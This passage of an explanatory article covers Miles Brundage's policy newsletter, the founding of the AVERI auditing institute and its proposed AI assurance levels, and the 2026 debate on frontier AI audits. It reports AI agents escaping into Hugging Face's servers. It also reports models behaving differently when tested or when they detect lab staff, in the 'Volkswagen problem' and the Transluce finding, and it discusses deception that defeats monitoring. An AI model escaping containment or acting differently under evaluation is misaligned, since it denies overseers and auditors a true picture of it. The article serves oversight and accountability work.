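In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage looked for points of agreement. He welcomed Vance's call to protect AI technology and chips from theft, and thought security could win bipartisan support because it was less ideological than safety. He also suggested that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. This was a generous interpretation because, as Brundage acknowledged, Vance had not said he was open to any new regulation. He inferred the position largely from which risks Vance had played down, along with a remark that safety could not be ignored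 entirely.

Brundage was more critical of Vance on two other subjects. He shared Vance's concern that large companies might shape safety rules to suit themselves, but pointed out that people outside the industry were also warning of serious risks. On jobs, Vance had promised that AI would be a tool for workers and not a replacement for them. Brundage, who had helped build a team on the subject, replied that there was no plan to make that happen.

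Other responses to JD Vance's speech were much less measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, headed his discussion "The Suicidal Accelerationist Speech by JD Vance", while The Free Press praised the speech as very good. Mowshowitz's view was closer to how the administration behaved over the next year. Platformer's 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that officials had "all but sneered" at AI safety until a new frontier model made them reconsider. That change lends little support to Brundage's hopeful interpretation of the speech, because the new model prompted it.

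### Citations in policy documents and research

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Brundage among 24 reviewers of its March 2025 draft. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, asking three academic and policy leaders for advice on regulating the technology. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party assessment and protection for whistleblowers.

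His influence on the text is impossible to isolate, because the working group also received more than 60 public submissions and summarised the feedback without attributing it. The report's 145 references include a 2019 paper Brundage co-wrote at OpenAI on the release of language models, but no newsletter posts. The report is therefore evidence that officials' advisers valued his expertise, but not that they used the newsletter.

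*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on strategy and open research questions, is a clearer case of direct citation in scholarship. It cites two newsletter posts from late 2024. In one, Brundage called for credible ways to signal that AI development is benign. In the other, he set out a vision for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The paper also cites the 2020 report, so its authors knew his formal work and still chose to cite the posts as well.

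## The newsletter's part in founding AVERI, and the dispute over auditing

Brundage co-founded AVERI in 2025 and announced it in the newsletter on 15 January 2026. In the about fifteen months since he had left OpenAI, he had used the newsletter to look for partners and work out publicly what to do next. When AVERI launched, outside audits of AI companies were still a specialist proposal. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI were both backing versions of the idea, and much of the debate had shifted to whether audits would work.

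### From a call for co-founders to an institute

In his October 2024 departure post, Brundage wrote that he had never started a nonprofit and needed help. He asked to hear from possible co-founders and from organisations that might host a semi-autonomous project, and linked a form for anyone interested. None of his six research areas was called auditing, but under regulation he wanted to work out how a company could prove that it was safe without giving away valuable or dangerous technology. One way to do this is to let an auditor see confidential material.

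In February 2025, Brundage wrote in *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* that he would leave five subjects largely to other people: making the public feel how fast AI is advancing, rules and infrastructure for AI agents, AI's effects on jobs, a transatlantic compromise over the EU's AI Act, and AI literacy. Economic effects had been one of his six areas the previous October. He thought his skills suited other problems better, but did not name those problems.

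The post closest to AVERI's eventual plan was *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, published in May. Most safety policy focused on whether a particular AI system was safe, and Brundage wanted policymakers to ask more often whether the company behind it would cause catastrophic risks. A thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and company habits affect how easy the theft is, such as how quickly staff patch software and whether they can open work accounts on personal phones. A company might also keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one, which outsiders would miss if they only looked at products about to launch.

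He also argued on practical grounds that reviewers with limited time could do a better job assessing safety policies, which changed less often than companies launched systems. Anthropic had publicly revised its safety policy at most four times, by his count, while each leading company had launched more than four systems in the same period.

He called the hardest case "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a company has strong reasons to cheat, an inspector cannot tell from the system it hands over whether that is the one it really uses, and so has to look at the company itself.

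Brundage acknowledged that others had made the general point, though he had not seen a sustained argument for it. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* made one, proposing that laws cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball had been writing and debating with Brundage since 2024, so the overlap may come from a shared conversation and does not show that the post gave them the idea.

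In June, Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* made audits one part of a wider scheme. Standards would define what counts as safe enough, incentives would make companies meet them, and evidence would show whether they had. He grouped audits under evidence, along with companies' own disclosures and whistleblower protections.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the institute as the culmination of 14 years of work on AI policy. He singled out the 2020 report that had proposed third-party audits, rather than a newsletter post, as the earlier publication behind it. Still, much of what is new in AVERI's version came from, or at least appeared earlier in, the May post: the focus on whole companies, the worry about internal use, and the idea of an "organisational safety case", a structured argument that a company as a whole is managing its risks.

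The newsletter's role in recruitment is less clear. Brundage did not say in the launch post whether any co-founder had answered the public call. Four people who commented on drafts of the departure post (Steven Adler, A. Feder Cooper, Charlotte Stix and Robert Trager) later co-wrote AVERI's main paper. Cooper also joined its staff, as did Grace Werner, Brundage's co-author in April 2025. At least some of the people involved were therefore in contact with him before they could have read the call. Fortune published an interview with him on the same day as the launch post, so the newsletter was not the only source of the announcement.

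### What an auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long paper with 48 authors released with the launch, sets out the plan. It calls for auditors to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and whether the company follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

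Auditors would examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They might read incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting notes, and interview staff. They could work on company premises or company-issued laptops to protect secrets.

The paper's main concern is abstraction error, its term for judging the whole by one part. An auditor might find that a chatbot's public interface is well defended and miss that the servers holding the model are not. Or the company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. The paper therefore calls for findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change.

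They also proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit would know how far to trust it. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
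| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision and interview all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
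| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, and short-notice inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company says it tests every powerful model for hacking ability before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks running private hacking tests on one system and reading the company's testing policy. The auditor could then report finding no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but would still have to trust the company that it had no other, untested models.

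At AAL-2 the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check the release records, to confirm that staff followed the policy for this model. At AAL-3 the auditor would also account for the company's computing power. Training a powerful model uses many chips, so a secret model should show up as unexplained computing time. The auditor would need this accounting, and sound monitoring, to say much about "every" model. At AAL-4 the auditor would not assume the monitoring was sound, and would check the chips and records for tampering.

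Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, roughly the best of existing practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They had AAL-4 in mind for checking an agreement between the US and China, which connects the paper to the case for cooperation Brundage had made in his posts on China.

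### Money, staff and early work

Kahn reported that at its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Brundage named six colleagues, so the institute had about half its planned staff. It has since added Nat Purser as director of US policy.

Kahn and the launch post list the same donors: Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, the investor Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered credits for their models. AVERI accepts such credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing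 institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage. OpenAI's 2024 offer to Brundage had included money as well as credits.

The rule closes the most obvious route to influence, but not all of them. Donors who work at AI companies may own shares in them. Other donors have a reason to want audits to become common, though this gives them no reason to be lenient with the companies. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, writes standards that audits would help to enforce, and Fathom campaigns for a market in independent verification.

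AVERI does not plan to sell audits. Brundage told Kahn that it was a think tank and was not trying to sign up "all the Fortune 500 companies as customers". His launch post mentioned plans for pilot audits to show that the work can be done. Other organisations would then do it at scale. No published account of a completed pilot has been found.

AVERI's documented work is mostly on standards and policy. It is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage called this an early "bronze standard" and wanted a more detailed gold one, covering matters such as when auditors should see how a company trains its models. His colleague Sean McGregor built BenchRisk, which rates how reliable AI tests are. Auditors could apply it to a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without publishing them. Brundage and Patricia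 Paskov are mentors for AVERI in a research programme at MATS.

### The turn to auditing in 2026

Brundage wrote in the launch post that public scrutiny of a technology usually either rises slowly over decades or jumps after an accident that kills many people. He based this on a rough exercise with AI chatbots and told readers not to take the details seriously. The events of 2026 fit neither pattern well. Scrutiny of AI jumped after an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's servers, but the harm was to computers rather than people.

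About two days after the news of that escape, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a bill in which audits were a major part. Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that companies should not keep private. But the bill was not a reaction to the escape, since Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had spent seven weeks revising an earlier discussion draft.

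In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September he urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act the same month, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

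In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Lori Trahan's office, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. It also asked for clearer auditing provisions and asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Purser wrote that the earlier draft had worried her, and that the sponsors had improved it after substantial engagement and feedback. Many other groups also commented, and nobody in the release credited AVERI with a particular provision.

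There is even less evidence that the newsletter mattered. Anton Leicht, in the same release, praised the bill for offering insight into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments", which closely resembles Brundage's argument of May 2025. But Leicht works at the Carnegie Endowment, which published Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper on the subject, so he had a closer source for the idea. Amodei has known Brundage's work at least since they co-wrote the 2018 report, but there is no sign that he took his September proposal from the newsletter or from AVERI.

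The bill is not law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described a revised version from Trahan that would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. It would also leave stronger state laws in place, which goes at least as far as AVERI had asked on that issue, though there is no evidence of whose objection prompted the change.

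### Whether audits would work

Brundage argued at the launch that people need not agree about the dangers of AI to support audits. He said that if AI is an ordinary technology, it should be independently tested, as electrical goods are, and that if it is more dangerous, the case for audits is stronger. The critics mostly accept this, but they doubt that auditors will be able to find the truth or that anyone will act on it.

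Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The 2026 paper is largely consistent with this view, because it includes staff interviews at every level.

His other complaint is harder to answer. He argues that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends and find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were criticising Amodei's plan, but AVERI's preferred audits would also bring auditors and staff together, for years at a time at AAL-3.

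Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These rules address money and careers but do little about friendships between auditors and company staff. A separate body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one the US created after the Enron accounting scandal, might catch an auditor who had grown too close to a company. The payment rule also starts only at AAL-3, so companies could still pay for the audits that are feasible now.

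Edwards also expected companies to choose what to redact for commercial and political reasons. Amodei had ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Anthropic would decide what counted as proprietary. AVERI's plan has a similar weakness, since the public might see only a summary or a redacted report. Boards would get the full version, but regulators would get it only in some cases.

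Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found a newer difficulty in August 2026. Models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and are more cautious with AI lab employees, though the average effect was small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, and that the field does not know how to solve this. This is a form of Brundage's Volkswagen problem that he did not emphasise in 2025. Even if an honest company hands over the right system, the auditor could still get a misleading result. The 2026 paper proposes that AAL-2 auditors use access to a model's internals to look for such behaviour, but they might not find it.

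Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, is more concerned with what happens after an audit finds a problem. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), Diakopoulos similarly treats audits as a source of information that others must act on.

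Brundage had already accepted this in June 2025. His preferred incentive was a federal law that would fine companies for breaking safety standards, and he also wanted pressure from insurers, investors and large customers. He told Kahn that insurers were "moving quickly". He and Bogen therefore disagree less than they seem to, but her point still counts against any law that requires audits without requiring companies to fix what the auditors find.

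Brundage's scheme addresses Bogen's second objection less well. In September, she co-wrote a paper warning that industry proposals for outside assessment focus on catastrophe and may overlook harms to civil rights and liberties. AVERI's scope extends beyond catastrophe to include addiction and self-harm. But the 2020 report also called for auditors to check claims about fairness and privacy, while the 2026 definition refers to safety and security.

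Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, and that others object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism. The main example was METR, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. One of its lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

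Curi did not mention AVERI, but the same doubts could apply to it. Its director spent six years at OpenAI, lab employees are among its donors, three METR staff co-wrote its main paper, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long funded work connected with effective altruism. AVERI can point to its rule on cash, its range of donors and its published donor list. Speaking of evaluators in general, AI companies told Curi that the field is small and that people who have worked at the labs understand the systems best. AVERI can fairly say the same, which explains its ties but does not remove the conflict of interest.

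Brundage wrote in the launch post that having government approve each model before release, instead of relying on private auditors, would "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". He gave no reason there, but the 2026 paper expresses concern about relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. He preferred an overseer of auditors that could pay better than government and still answer to the public, with the power to impose fines or withdraw accreditation. Amodei's call in June for a government power to block dangerous models may be compatible with this view, though it sounds like the opposite. A power to stop a release in an emergency does not require officials to approve every release, and Brundage and his co-authors thought that AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement anyway.
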